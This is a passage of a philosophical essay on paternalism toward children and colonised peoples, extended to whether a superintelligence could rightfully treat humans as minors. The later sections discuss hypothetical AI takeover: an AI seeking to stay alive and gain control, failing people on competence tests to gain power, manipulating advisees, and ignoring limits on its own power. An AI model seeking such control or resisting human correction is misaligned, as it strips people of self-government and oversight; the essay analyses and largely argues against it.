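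Gerald Dworkin had proposed allowing paternalism only where it preserves a wider range of freedom, but Schrag thought this would hardly help, because a government could still ban certain foods now so that people had more choices after 60. Schrag also saw no solution in a threshold of experience beyond which freedom is absolute. People below the threshold would be denied freedom because they may make disastrous choices, and nothing guarantees that most adults will always be above it.

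Schrag admitted that the danger was small. Most adults are probably the best judges of their own interests. Even if some were not, he doubted that anyone could find them kind guardians, because the guardians would lack the natural sympathy that parents have for their children. He expected such relations to sink into "the vilest exploitation". But adults already need a doctor's permission to buy powerful drugs, and he could imagine the same approach spreading to work and personal relationships as knowledge grew.

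He therefore chose to keep a firm boundary between children and adults, although he believed that the facts did not support one. He reasoned that how people picture growing up affects how they treat one another, and that a sharp line helps protect adults from paternalism. He accepted that some would call this a "noble lie", the term for a myth that Plato's rulers would teach citizens for their own good, but said it was one "we all believe for our own good". He suggested that 14 or 15 might be a better age for the boundary than 21.

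On this argument, an able 17-year-old would remain under her parents' authority to protect adults from being treated as minors. That is unfair to her, but Schrag's lower age reduces the unfairness a great deal, since far fewer people under 14 could manage their own lives.

### Replies to Schrag

Two replies appeared in the same journal, *Philosophy*, in 1980. In *Children's Liberation*, Reed and Johnston (1980) agreed that philosophers would almost universally condemn the Namuh under a neutral description. But they thought it "very obvious" that human development is a continuum, and so called Schrag's concern about a noble lie "well founded".

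This is a serious problem if the boundary protects adults only while they believe in it, because a myth that anyone can see through won't stop a determined guardian. But Schrag doesn't need the myth. A country could make it a rule that nobody over a certain age will have a guardian merely for being less able than somebody else, on the grounds that guardians abuse their power. Citizens could support this rule without believing that people change overnight on a birthday.

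Geoffrey Scarre's reply, *Children and Paternalism*, argued that philosophers should look for what makes it reasonable to coerce any person for their own good and then see who has it, instead of searching for a quality that separates all adults from all children. His answer was irrationality in someone who has no system of purposes. He thought adults have plans and policies of their own, even bad ones, but children don't, so adults may supply them when a child's irrationality threatens the child's well-being. Scarre would leave alone an alcoholic who knows he should stop drinking and can't, because he still has plans.

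Scarre's test has an important advantage over comparing abilities. If the test is whether someone has plans, a cleverer person with better plans gains no authority over someone with mediocre ones. But the alcoholic's drinking doesn't seem to belong to any plan of his, and many ten-year-olds have plans.

*Rationality and Paternalism* (1982), a later reply in the journal, finds a further problem in the idea of threatened well-being. Sometimes a person is about to suffer a disaster he doesn't want because he is ignorant of the danger, as with Mill's man on the bridge. In other cases, the person who interferes decides what counts as the other's well-being. Stopping the man on the bridge is easy to justify, but the same justification could never extend to regulating a whole childhood. The distinction matters just as much for adults, because a ruler can describe almost any policy as saving people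 from harm.

In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the term of the time, Daniel Wikler asked why people of average intelligence may overrule people with mild intellectual disabilities. If the only reason is better judgment, a more gifted class could overrule people of average intelligence too. Wikler pointed out that a rule of leaving alone anyone who can manage the ordinary tasks of life would not fully protect average people, because society partly decides how hard those tasks are. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes a later chapter in which Wikler observes that people with mild disabilities often don't seem slow on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to a city. A gifted majority could therefore make average people incompetent by writing contracts and laws that only the gifted could follow.

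Limited guardianship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides only the matters a person cannot manage, is better for people with intellectual disabilities than giving all of them one lesser status. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* defends it and criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. A woman might need a guardian to manage an inheritance and still choose her own job and flat. Historical attempts to put whole peoples under guardians made far less effort to find out what each person could do.

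### Mill's peoples in their nonage

European empires ruled other adults for their own good on a vast scale, though Schrag wrote as though such rule was a remote possibility. The empires' defenders often compared the people they ruled to children. This is collective minority, the status of a minor given to a whole people or group of adults at once. How bad it was depended partly on who judged whether the people were ready to leave it, whether it had an end date, and how it ended.

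Mill's principle of liberty is the usual starting point for modern debate about paternalism, as *Paternalism towards children* explains. But the principle protects only "any member of a civilized community". In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill excluded children and then, "for the same reason", peoples he considered backward. He described these peoples as being in their "nonage", an old legal word for minority. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if it aimed at their improvement and actually achieved it. Their nonage would end when they became able to improve through free and equal discussion.

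That is a test of readiness, but Mill left it to the rulers to decide who had passed. He was not a neutral judge, having worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India. In 1823, the year he joined, Rammohun Roy and others in Calcutta petitioned against new controls on the press. They argued that the rulers of a vast empire are bound to make mistakes and need to hear about them. Their petition is strong evidence that Indians could take part in free discussion.

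Mill set no date for Indian self-government, and nobody ever declared that India had met his standard. In 1892 London voters elected an Indian, Dadabhai Naoroji, to the House of Commons, while Indians still had no elected parliament of their own. India became independent in 1947 because of decades of mass protest and a world war that left Britain much weaker, not because Indians had suddenly become capable of discussion.

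The comparison with children was also wrong from the start, because small children need other people to keep them alive, while Indian adults were already growing food, running businesses and bringing up children of their own. Even if Mill had been right that their governments were bad, that would not have shown that the people were like children.

### The Cherokee as wards

In the late 1820s the state of Georgia claimed authority over Cherokee land and declared Cherokee laws void. The Cherokee Nation asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop it. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Cherokee could not bring the case because they were not a foreign state. He called Native American peoples "domestic dependent nations" in "a state of pupilage", and wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian".

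An ordinary ward can get a guardian's help in court. The Cherokee's supposed guardian was the federal government, and President Andrew Jackson wanted them to leave their land. Marshall's comparison therefore left them with neither an adult's right to sue nor a guardian who would act for them.

Marshall wrote that most of the judges accepted that the Cherokee were a distinct political society, "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". They had a written constitution of 1827, courts, and a newspaper printed in Cherokee and English. Marshall called them pupils even though the Court did not find them unfit to govern themselves. He gave no date for the end of their pupilage, but he wrote that the United States claimed a title to their land that would take effect when their right to occupy it ended, and that "meanwhile" they were pupils. Their pupilage therefore pointed toward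 the loss of their land, whereas a child's minority ends in adult rights.

Marshall largely changed course a year later. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) he held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, and that a weaker nation does not give up its right to govern itself by accepting a stronger one's protection. Minority combines protection with a loss of liberty, and Marshall saw that a people could have the protection without the loss. The federal government still forced the Cherokee to move west in 1838 and 1839, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

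American officials kept using the language of wardship long afterwards. A 1906 law let the Secretary of the Interior decide whether individual Native Americans whose plots of land the government held in trust were "competent and capable" of managing their affairs. Those judged competent received full ownership, so they could sell the land and had to pay tax on it. This benefited people who wanted to buy the land, and many Native owners soon lost theirs.

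In 1953 Congress resolved to end the tribes' "status as wards". It did so by withdrawing federal recognition and services from more than 100 tribes, often against their wishes. It later restored recognition to many of them. The tribes therefore had reason to fear a guardian who chose when to release them, as well as one who refused to. They wanted something closer to *Worcester*, with both protection and self-government. Tribes now have governments of their own, and the federal government still owes them duties as a trustee.

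### The League's sacred trust

After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919), the forerunner of the United Nations, described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves". It called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation" and placed them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations" holding mandates from the League.

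The drafters sorted these peoples into three grades. They provisionally recognised some former Ottoman communities as independent, subject to advice and assistance until they could "stand alone". They judged that peoples in Central Africa needed a foreign administration. The ruling power could govern South West Africa and some Pacific islands as if they were part of its own territory. The Covenant set no end date for any of the three grades.

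| Territory | Ruling power | Status under Article 22 | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Britain | advice until able to stand alone | 1932 |
| Syria | France | advice until able to stand alone | 1946 |
| Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) | Britain | foreign administration | 1961 |
| Nauru | Australia, also for Britain and New Zealand | governed as part of the ruler's territory | 1968 |
| South West Africa (now Namibia) | South Africa | governed as part of the ruler's territory | 1990 |

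Unlike Mill, the drafters subjected the rulers to some outside oversight. Each ruling power had to send the League an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. But many of its members had been colonial officials, and the commission could only give advice. The Covenant also required that the wishes of the former Ottoman communities be "a principal consideration" in choosing who would rule them. An American commission that toured Syria in 1919 found strong opposition to French rule. France received the mandate anyway, and its army took Damascus in 1920.

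Iraq was the only territory that the League itself released as ready. Britain vouched for it, but also wanted to spend less there and had secured the right to keep its air bases. In 1933, less than a year after independence, Iraqi soldiers massacred hundreds of Assyrians, a Christian minority. The League may have been right to let Iraq go, but the case shows that a guardian can have selfish reasons for calling a people ready as well as for calling them unready.

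South Africa had selfish reasons to stay in South West Africa, where it imposed racial segregation, and it refused to leave after the UN General Assembly declared its mandate over in 1966. Independence came only after a long guerrilla war. Someone born there in 1915, the year South African troops captured the territory, would have been about 75 by then. The "tutelage" was temporary for the people as a whole, but an individual in a mandated territory could grow old under it with no prospect of outgrowing it the way a child outgrows minority at 18.

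In 1950 the UN placed Somaliland, a former Italian colony, under Italian administration and decided that it would become independent after ten years, much as a child comes of age on a set birthday. Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, a few months early. The fixed date meant that Italy could not prolong its rule by finding the Somalis unready, and gave it a reason to start handing over the administration. It didn't ensure that the new state would be well governed, and the army seized power in 1969. But it was still much better than "until such time as they are able to stand alone", which let the ruling power stay longer if it failed to prepare people for independence.

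### Independence without a test

On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, a declaration on independence for colonial countries, by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The Assembly stated that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It called for immediate steps to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations".

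After this, a colonial power could no longer claim the Assembly's support for waiting until a people was judged ready, whoever made the judgment. The resolution was not binding in itself, and Portugal fought to keep its African colonies until the 1970s. The resolution also did not require every territory to become a separate state, because each people was to decide its own status.

The obvious objection is that some countries really were unprepared. When the Belgian Congo became independent that June, it had, by the usual estimates, fewer than 30 university graduates among some 14 million people. Its army mutinied within days, the province of Katanga broke away, and the country fell into civil war. The delegates who voted in December had been following these events for months.

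But Belgium had ruled the Congo for more than 50 years and was largely responsible for the lack of graduates. If unpreparedness justified waiting, a colonial power could stay as long as it neglected to educate people. The Congo's collapse also had causes that waiting longer might not have removed, including Belgium's military intervention and its support for Katanga. The case shows that leaving without preparation can be disastrous, which is a reason to prepare people quickly but a poor reason to trust the same government with another 30 years.

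By using the word "pretext", the Assembly refused to let the people who benefited from colonial rule use ignorance as a reason to continue it. It did not say that training was useless or that ignorance did no harm. Holt made much the same argument about compulsory helpers, who can create the helplessness they need.

A new country could also borrow abilities that its citizens lacked, as Cohen wanted children to do. Many new countries hired foreign engineers, judges and teachers, often from the former colonial power, but their governments could now ignore the advice or send the advisers home. This worked because these countries had plenty of adults able to judge whether the help was any good. A four-year-old cannot judge this, so the Assembly's rule gives no reason to abolish minority for her. The rule does count against using a parent's failure to prepare a 17-year-old as a reason to keep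 her under that parent's control.

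## Would these arguments make humans the minors of a superintelligence?

Colonial rulers who compared whole peoples to children were wrong about how much they differed in ability from the people they ruled. A superintelligence, by contrast, would be far more capable than the humans it ruled, so anyone who thinks greater ability gives a right to rule would have to accept its authority. But most arguments for treating children as minors depend on more than a difference in ability, and they fail for adult humans. The best reason for a superintelligence to limit human freedom would be that some human choices could kill millions of people. That reason would apply to dangerous choices by anyone, however competent, so it does not require treating humans as minors.

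Holt, Schapiro and Franklin-Hall wrote about children, and extending their arguments to a superintelligence is an inference none of them draws. Schrag came closest when he worried that a few far-sighted people might restrain everyone else.

### Mothers, parents and conservators

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, made the best-known proposal for a relation like this. At a conference in August 2025 he said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He expects any clever enough AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control, so he doesn't think humans can keep it in check by dominating it. The only case he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, and he said that an AI that doesn't parent humans will replace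 them.

A baby controls its mother only in a loose sense. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning by crying, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it has an operation. Under Hinton's proposal, humans would therefore have strong welfare rights, but only the liberties that the AI thought good for them. He might reply that a good mother wants her child to become independent. But BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* describes a 2026 talk in Toronto in which he said on a slide that the AI should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Humans would never become the AI's equals, as a baby can become its mother's.

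Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he expects it to arrive anyway. In Toronto he described the maternal proposal as "the best I can do here, so far".

Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the maternal-instinct metaphor sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice come naturally to women. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who doubts that an AI guardian could have maternal instincts because they depend on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine that only simulated caring might stop when its incentives changed. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects the aim of building such a guardian. According to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025), she replied that humans must stay in control from the beginning.

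In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In a small simulated world, a "mother" network trains another network to bring water to thirsty people. The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, though Balogh claims no guarantee outside the worlds described in the paper. The task's rules count poisoning people and failing to help them in time as harms, but they don't count helping people against their will. So the experiment tests whether a machine keeps caring for people, but not whether it would respect a refusal of help.

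Other people interested in AI safety have compared a superintelligence to a parent whose goal is the child's independence. Such a superintelligence would let people make small mistakes in safe conditions, withdraw its support as they became more capable, and give humanity more control over its affairs as civilisation matured. This approach is closer than Hinton's proposal to what O'Neill and Purdy expect of human parents, and humanity would have something like a childhood that eventually ends.

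The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold think that making a superintelligence safe would tend to put humans in a position like that of minors. Humans treat each other and other animals badly, so a powerful AI that merely copied our values would be dangerous, and we should want it to be morally better than we are. But a machine that held to higher standards would probably discourage some things people now do, such as favouring their own group over strangers. Price and Vold point out that losing a freedom can be progress, as when societies stopped people from keeping slaves or sending children to work in factories. They still ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well made that we might not notice them.

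Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks people would lose something essential even if the AI always acted in their interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which an American judge takes away an adult's power to run their own affairs and gives it to a guardian. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, her schedule and whether she could marry. The arrangement lasted from 2008 to 2021, although she toured the world for part of that time.

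### What humans would lose, and to whom

Minors are protected, so an AI that killed people or worked them to death would not be treating them as minors. The question is about a superintelligence that looks after people and has the final say.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways people could be disempowered. They are disenfranchised if they no longer influence how civilisation develops. They are incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form relationships. They are dominated if someone has illegitimate power over them. Under a kind guardian, people might be disenfranchised and dominated without being incapacitated, much like a child in a happy home.

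Disenfranchisement would cover decisions that people now make together, such as which laws to pass, whether to fight a war and whether to build another AI. A superintelligence could take over all of these and still let people choose their own jobs and partners, or it could control private decisions too. Krook imagines a self-driving car that won't take you to your best friend's birthday party because the roads are dangerous on a wet night. The car is treating you as a minor if it refuses for your sake, but if it refuses because you might hit a pedestrian, it is doing what traffic laws already do to adults.

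A superintelligence might also have power over people without using it. Bales follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that being able to control someone is enough to dominate them, and reports the argument that humans should want to avoid even this unused power. On that view, even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people, because they could live as they liked only as long as it let them. Parents have unused power over their children too, but a court can remove a child from a cruel home, and the power ends at 18. The objection is much stronger against a superintelligence, because it might not be subject to any court.

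The guardians might be a few humans rather than the AI. Boran points out that a small, privileged group of people is building these systems. If a company could tell a superintelligence what to do, its directors would have the final say, and everyone else would be their minors. The directors would be no wiser than the people they ruled, so their position would be like that of the colonial powers. The gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence could be a reason for this authority only if the AI made the decisions itself.

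### Where the standard of competence is set

A line at 18 is hard to defend partly because many 16-year-olds have abilities that some adults lack. A line between humans and a superintelligence would have few such overlaps, so the charge that it is arbitrary would be much weaker.

But a wide gap in ability doesn't show that the less able beings are incompetent, since competence only requires enough ability for the decision in question. A 40-year-old woman who borrows money for a car has to understand what she will owe each month and what happens if she stops paying. A superintelligence might also predict interest rates and her chances of losing her job, but its knowledge doesn't make the loan any harder for her to understand.

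Existing law doesn't let someone take over another person's decisions just because they would decide better. Krook misses this when he writes that an AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over our decisions because ours would be worse. He says himself that courts treat conservatorship as a last resort, for people who can't protect their own interests. An accountant may make much better decisions about his client's money than she does, but no judge would make him her guardian for that reason.

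Someone might answer that competence should be relative, so that anyone much less capable than another being should be that being's minor. Wikler feared that this rule would give a gifted class authority over average people. The rule would also make the superintelligence a minor if engineers, or the superintelligence itself, later built a much more capable system. Only the most capable beings would count as adults. A superintelligence that claimed authority on this ground would have to be ready to give it up to a much more capable successor.

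An absolute standard protects people better, but not completely, because a superintelligence could change how much ability ordinary life requires. Wikler made this point about a gifted majority that wrote contracts only the gifted could follow. Bales mentions a similar possibility, that people might use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand. A woman who could manage a car loan in 2026 might then face a loan negotiated between AI systems, with terms nobody could explain to her. She would be incompetent to sign it, but requiring loans that people can understand, as consumer law already does to some extent, would be a better remedy than appointing a guardian for her.

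Some decisions might be beyond us however well anyone explained them. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who serve ants as faithfully as they can. A fungus is killing the colonies. The humans understand infectious disease but can't explain it to the ants, so if they may only give the ants information, the colonies die. If they may act on what they think the ants would want, they have to guess what an ant would think about space travel, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer. The humans might end up simply deciding what is good for ants.

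How much this matters for us depends on how much more a superintelligence would know than we do. If it knew every subject about as well as a very talented person could know one after a lifetime of study, Conitzer says, people could still usefully weigh in on decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that the gap would stay so small.

Even if the gap in competence between humans and a superintelligence were enormous, the argument from competence would cover only the decisions that people can't understand. Perhaps no human could judge a plan to alter the sun, but people could still judge whether they want to leave their jobs. English doctors already assess a child's Gillick competence separately for each decision. A superintelligence that did the same might decide a few very strange questions for us and leave the rest to us.

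### An examiner that could assess everyone

States use birthdays because they can't examine millions of people fairly at a reasonable cost. A superintelligence probably could. It might judge each person's understanding of each decision from an ordinary conversation, without an exam or certificate. It could also measure self-control under pressure, which interviews by human examiners tend to miss.

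A government can defend an age limit to a competent 17-year-old by saying that assessing her competence would be too expensive or too dangerous. A superintelligence that could assess people in minutes could not use that defence to treat her, or any adult, as a minor without checking. Nearly all adults would pass by the standards the law now applies to them.

The same examiner might take rights away from people who have them now. Some adults who manage their own money would fail any serious test of financial judgement, and the mechanic of 40 who smokes because his friends do might fail a test of whether he has thought about his health. The difficulty of testing now protects such people, though it also burdens competent teenagers. If testing were easy, these adults would need an explicit right to make bad decisions.

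Even a very accurate examiner would make many mistakes. If nearly all of the world's roughly six billion adults were competent and the examiner was wrong about 1% of them, it would wrongly make about 60 million people minors. They would need somewhere to appeal, but a court of humans might not be able to follow the examiner's reasons, and a court of similar AIs might share its errors.

A superintelligence that ran its own test of human competence might also have an interest in the result, as the colonial powers did. It would choose the standard, mark the answers and gain control over whoever failed. Hinton expects AI systems to seek control because it helps them achieve almost any goal. If he is right, a superintelligence could have a motive to fail people even if it did not dislike them.

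A superintelligence's self-interest would be harder to expose than a colonial official's. When Rammohun Roy and others petitioned against controls on the Calcutta press, anyone who read the petition could see that they were capable of free discussion. If a superintelligence said that we were overlooking a danger too complicated for us to grasp, we could not tell whether it was being honest. It might have predicted that we would not understand its reasons, so our objections would count as evidence for its claim.

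Hinton would reply that a maternal AI cares more about us than about itself. That would remove the selfish motive if developers could be sure they had succeeded. But a selfless examiner can still be too sure that people need it. Holt's complaint about helpers was mostly about well-meaning people who had come to think of those in their care as helpless.

The UN General Assembly dealt with a similar problem in 1960 by refusing to let colonial powers use a colony's unpreparedness as a pretext for staying. Humans could adopt the same rule in advance. A superintelligence could then offer people help, but it would not be entitled to rule them, however poorly they did on its test.

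### Wills and lives already under way

Schapiro argues that small children have no settled will to override. Of these arguments, hers transfers worst to adult humans, who have plans, principles and promises to other people and don't lose them when something cleverer comes into existence. Noggle's argument fails for the same reason, since most adults have fairly stable values and care about their own future.

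A superintelligence might hold that a human will is too crude to count as one, and see a person's plan for the next 20 years much as we see a four-year-old's plan for the afternoon. But Godwin's objection to Schapiro applies here too. A standard strict enough to exclude adult humans would also leave adults without authority over children. If the standard is modest enough for adults to meet, the superintelligence can't use it to claim authority over us.

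The superintelligence could still interfere in some cases where most liberals already accept interference. In Mill's example, a bystander may grab a man who doesn't know that the bridge ahead is about to collapse. A superintelligence would know about far more hidden dangers than any bystander, such as a drug interaction that no doctor has noticed. If it physically stopped people whenever it knew of a danger they didn't, it might interfere constantly, each time for a reason that Mill would accept.

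A superintelligence could usually do better by warning people. Grabbing the man makes sense when there is no time to warn him, but it could often give its warning months earlier. Anyone who crossed after that would be acting on his own judgement. Dangers that it couldn't explain are harder. If it could only say "please don't open that laboratory; you wouldn't understand why", a sensible person might trust it if its earlier warnings had been right. That would be her decision, much as patients decide to trust surgeons whose work they can't assess.

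Godwin describes two patients with infected feet, one aged 12 and the other 42. Today only the adult's choice to keep his foot is final. If a superintelligence treated him as a minor, his choice could be overruled like the child's. He would understand his odds as well as he does now, and the only difference would be that someone knew more than his doctor.

Franklin-Hall's argument depends on a person's stage of life, not on the gap in ability. He allows adults to overrule a competent 16-year-old partly because she has not yet begun to direct her own life, as most adults have. By his conditions, a superintelligence would have no right to send a 50-year-old baker back to school for her own good, even if the lessons were excellent, because it would be interrupting a life she already directs. Spears's conservatorship similarly returned an adult to a minor's position, since she had a career and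 her own money before a judge gave her father control of them.

People born after a superintelligence took charge are a harder case. The condition that independent lives not be interrupted wouldn't protect them, because they would never have been allowed to live independently. A government that kept everyone a minor until 25 could satisfy the condition in the same way. People born under a superintelligence would have to rely on Franklin-Hall's requirement that young people gain full authority over their lives as a matter of course, early enough to use it.

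### Growing up with no age of majority

Purdy defends limits on children because she thinks limits prepare them for adult life, and O'Neill stresses that adults have a duty to help children out of childhood. Both arguments depend on children eventually becoming adults. Adult humans have already grown up, and a guardian's care won't make us superintelligent unless someone changes our brains. If we had to become as capable as our guardian to be released, we would remain minors for life.

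The idea of increasing human agency as civilisation matures avoids this because humanity would come of age when it was wise enough to manage its own affairs, whether or not it had caught up with the AI. This makes more sense, but it is still a test of readiness with no date, like the League of Nations' promise to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves". A child who lives under restrictions gains an adult's rights when she grows up, but a person born in the year this arrangement began might die at 80 while civilisation was still maturing. Her great-grandchildren's freedom would not compensate her.

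A whole civilisation also doesn't mature the way a child does. A child's brain develops on a fairly predictable schedule, so a state can set an age of majority in advance and be roughly right. Nobody knows how long humanity would take to become wiser, or how to recognise that it had. Some people are already wise enough to run their own lives, and releasing everyone at once would make them wait for the rest. This would wrong them much as an age of majority wrongs a competent 17-year-old, but the wait could last a lifetime.

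A superintelligence might offer to improve people's minds until they were ready for adulthood, and some would accept. But the guardian would then control the only route to it. People who wanted to keep the minds they have would remain minors forever, denied adult rights because they refused the change.

If a superintelligence's medicine let us live as long as Franklin-Hall's Methuselahs, the superintelligence might propose a century of schooling for everyone, with a fixed end date. This would come much closer to meeting his conditions than an indefinite guardianship, especially for people born into such schooling. But the years of obedience would still be a great loss to anyone who was competent long before the end.

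### A guardian nobody can leave

Holt wanted children to have the right to leave bad guardians for others, which works only if other guardians are available. If one superintelligence ruled the whole world, humans would have no other guardian to choose. They could only ask the superintelligence to release them, and Holt wanted to free children from having to depend on their guardians' permission to leave.

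Boran reports that Hinton wants AIs to be mothers partly because people can dismiss an assistant but can't dismiss their mother. This protects a baby, who would soon die if it could dismiss its mother. An adult doesn't need that protection, and would lose the ability to get rid of bad advisers, employers and governments, which is the main protection adults have against them.

With several superintelligences, people could perhaps choose among them and move if one became too strict. Bales suggests that if some AI systems cared about human flourishing and others didn't, the caring ones might build institutions to protect people from the rest. These institutions would be a little like the courts and neighbours who watch over parents. But the protection would depend on the systems staying independent of one another. If they found it easier to cooperate with each other than with us, they might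 agree on a common policy, and choosing among them would make no difference.

A single superintelligence could also set aside places where people ran their own affairs without its help. People could then leave Price and Vold's zoo. This would be an improvement, but Holt would probably want to know who was allowed to stop them from leaving.

The longer people stayed under a guardian, the harder it might be for them to leave, and the superintelligence could eventually say truthfully that they were unable to manage without it. Krook predicts that people will lose skills as they hand over decisions, just as workers lose skills when machines take over their tasks. He cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey is thin evidence for such a large prediction, because the workers were describing their own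 thinking and the results can't show that reliance on AI caused the difference, let alone that it would last. Still, Holt described the same mechanism in human helpers, who he thought create the helplessness they need.

Cohen's alternative to guardianship is advice, which works much better for adults than for four-year-olds. People could borrow a superintelligence's abilities as they now borrow a lawyer's, by listening to it and then deciding. Someone who followed its advice every day would still be an adult as long as she could stop. But Hinton compares a very intelligent AI to an adult who can get a three-year-old to do almost anything. An adviser who could talk anyone into anything would have the same power as a guardian, and people might never notice that they had stopped making the decisions. So people would need some protection against manipulation, such as a second adviser whose job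 was to find faults in the first one's arguments.

### The case for the guardian

The arguments so far have been about whether humans are the sort of beings who should have a guardian. A defender of guardianship could say that this is the wrong thing to worry about if going without a guardian could lead to catastrophe. A teenager's bad choice may ruin her own year or, at worst, kill several people on a road. Humans with very powerful technology could start a war or release a disease that killed billions. By the reasoning used for age limits, the more harm incompetent people's choices could do, the stricter the limits should be.

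This is a serious argument, and it justifies some restrictions. But a man trying to build a plague is a danger to others, and states already stop competent adults from doing this. Forcing him to stop is no more paternalistic than arresting a burglar. The argument therefore supports a superintelligence that polices the most dangerous acts, but not one that controls whom people marry or what they eat.

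Driving is one borderline case. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A government could use figures like these to justify banning human drivers from public roads, because their mistakes injure other people. That might be a good law, but almost everything people do affects somebody else a little, and a superintelligence could calculate all of those effects. If it policed them all, it would control people as a parent controls a child, so people would have to limit it to preventing serious and likely harms, as they do with human police.

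High stakes make a trustworthy guardian more valuable, but they also make it more dangerous to be wrong about whether a guardian is trustworthy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans left to themselves have a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century. A trustworthy superintelligence in charge would cut this to 1%, but an untrustworthy one would certainly destroy it. Giving a superintelligence control then reduces the total risk only if the chance that it is untrustworthy is below about 9%. If that chance is 5%, the total risk falls to about 6%, and if it is 20%, the total risk rises to about 21%. These figures count only survival, so someone who also valued freedom would want the chance to be lower still.

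Under something like limited guardianship, a superintelligence might have a veto over a short list of weapons and nothing else. People would keep nearly all their present liberties. This arrangement would not answer the objection about unused power, because a system strong enough to enforce the veto everywhere might be strong enough to ignore the limits on its own power. People could rely on the list only if something stopped the superintelligence from adding to it.

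A fixed end date would have the same weakness. Italy's rule over Somaliland ended on time partly because Italy answered to the UN and had much stronger countries around it. A superintelligence would give up power on time if it wanted to, or if humans could still end its rule. In that second case, it would be less like a guardian than like an emergency government that voters can dismiss.

Perhaps people could agree to have a superintelligence as their guardian. Bales denies that a basketball coach disempowers players by deciding how they train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. Children never agree to their upbringing, so consent could make a guardian more acceptable for adults than for children. An adult who asked a superintelligence to run her finances, and could change her mind, would have no grounds for complaint.

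Consent from a whole species is much harder to get. If 70% voted in favour, the other 30% would become minors against their will, and people not yet born could not vote. The superintelligence might also be the most persuasive campaigner. The coach's authority is harmless partly because players can leave the team. If people could never withdraw their consent, the first generation would be deciding for all later ones.

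Krook thinks people will hand over decisions gradually, beginning with songs and films and moving on to partners and careers, because each step saves effort or gives a better result. Without ever facing a single vote, they could end up with an arrangement they would have refused at the start, like the man in Quinn's example who turns up a painful dial one notch at a time. Agreeing to a series of small, sensible steps is therefore weak evidence that they agreed to the final arrangement. It would help if each step were easy to undo. Nobody has tried being ruled by a superintelligence, so, as with new freedoms for children, people should begin where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

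Finally, Hinton could say that people won't get to choose whether a superintelligence has power over them, only what it is like. If he is right, a maternal one would be far better than an indifferent one, and his proposal would be worth working on. Li rejects the premise because she thinks humans can stay in control. But even if Hinton is right, his argument shows only that a caring guardian is the least bad ruler available. It doesn't show that humans belong under a guardian, just as a prisoner's good reason to hope for a kind warder doesn't show that he belongs in prison.

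The verdicts on adult humans in this table are inferences from the arguments, and none of the philosophers named drew them. The verdicts on 17-year-olds are about those who are already competent.

| Argument | For a competent 17-year-old | For adult humans under a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Minors lack competence (the standard view) | Fails for her, though true of some others her age | Fails, except for decisions that no human can understand |
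| A birthday is a cheap proxy for competence | Holds in part, because testing everyone is costly and open to abuse | Fails, because a superintelligence could assess each person |
| Minors have no settled will (Schapiro, Noggle) | Fails for most people by about 15 | Fails |
| Limits build character (Purdy) | Weak, for lack of evidence at this age | Fails, because adults have already grown up |
| Minority is a stage that people leave (O'Neill) | Shows that it need not be oppression, but not that she should wait | Fails, because no release is due |
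| She is at the beginning of her life (Franklin-Hall) | Holds for good schooling and perhaps large debts, but not for voting | Fails for people with lives under way, and for those born later unless they gain full authority in good time |
| A firm line protects adults from guardians (Schrag) | Holds weakly, and suits a line at 14 or 15 better than one at 18 | Counts against a guardian |
| People need a right to escape their helpers (Holt) | Supports a right to leave home | Counts against a guardian, but escape is impossible if there is only one |
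| Advisers can supply missing abilities (Cohen) | Supports advice in place of control | Supports advice in place of control, if people can follow it and the adviser doesn't manipulate them |
| Some choices endanger other people | Justifies limits on acts such as dangerous driving, at any age | Justifies limits on acts such as building a plague, but not minority |
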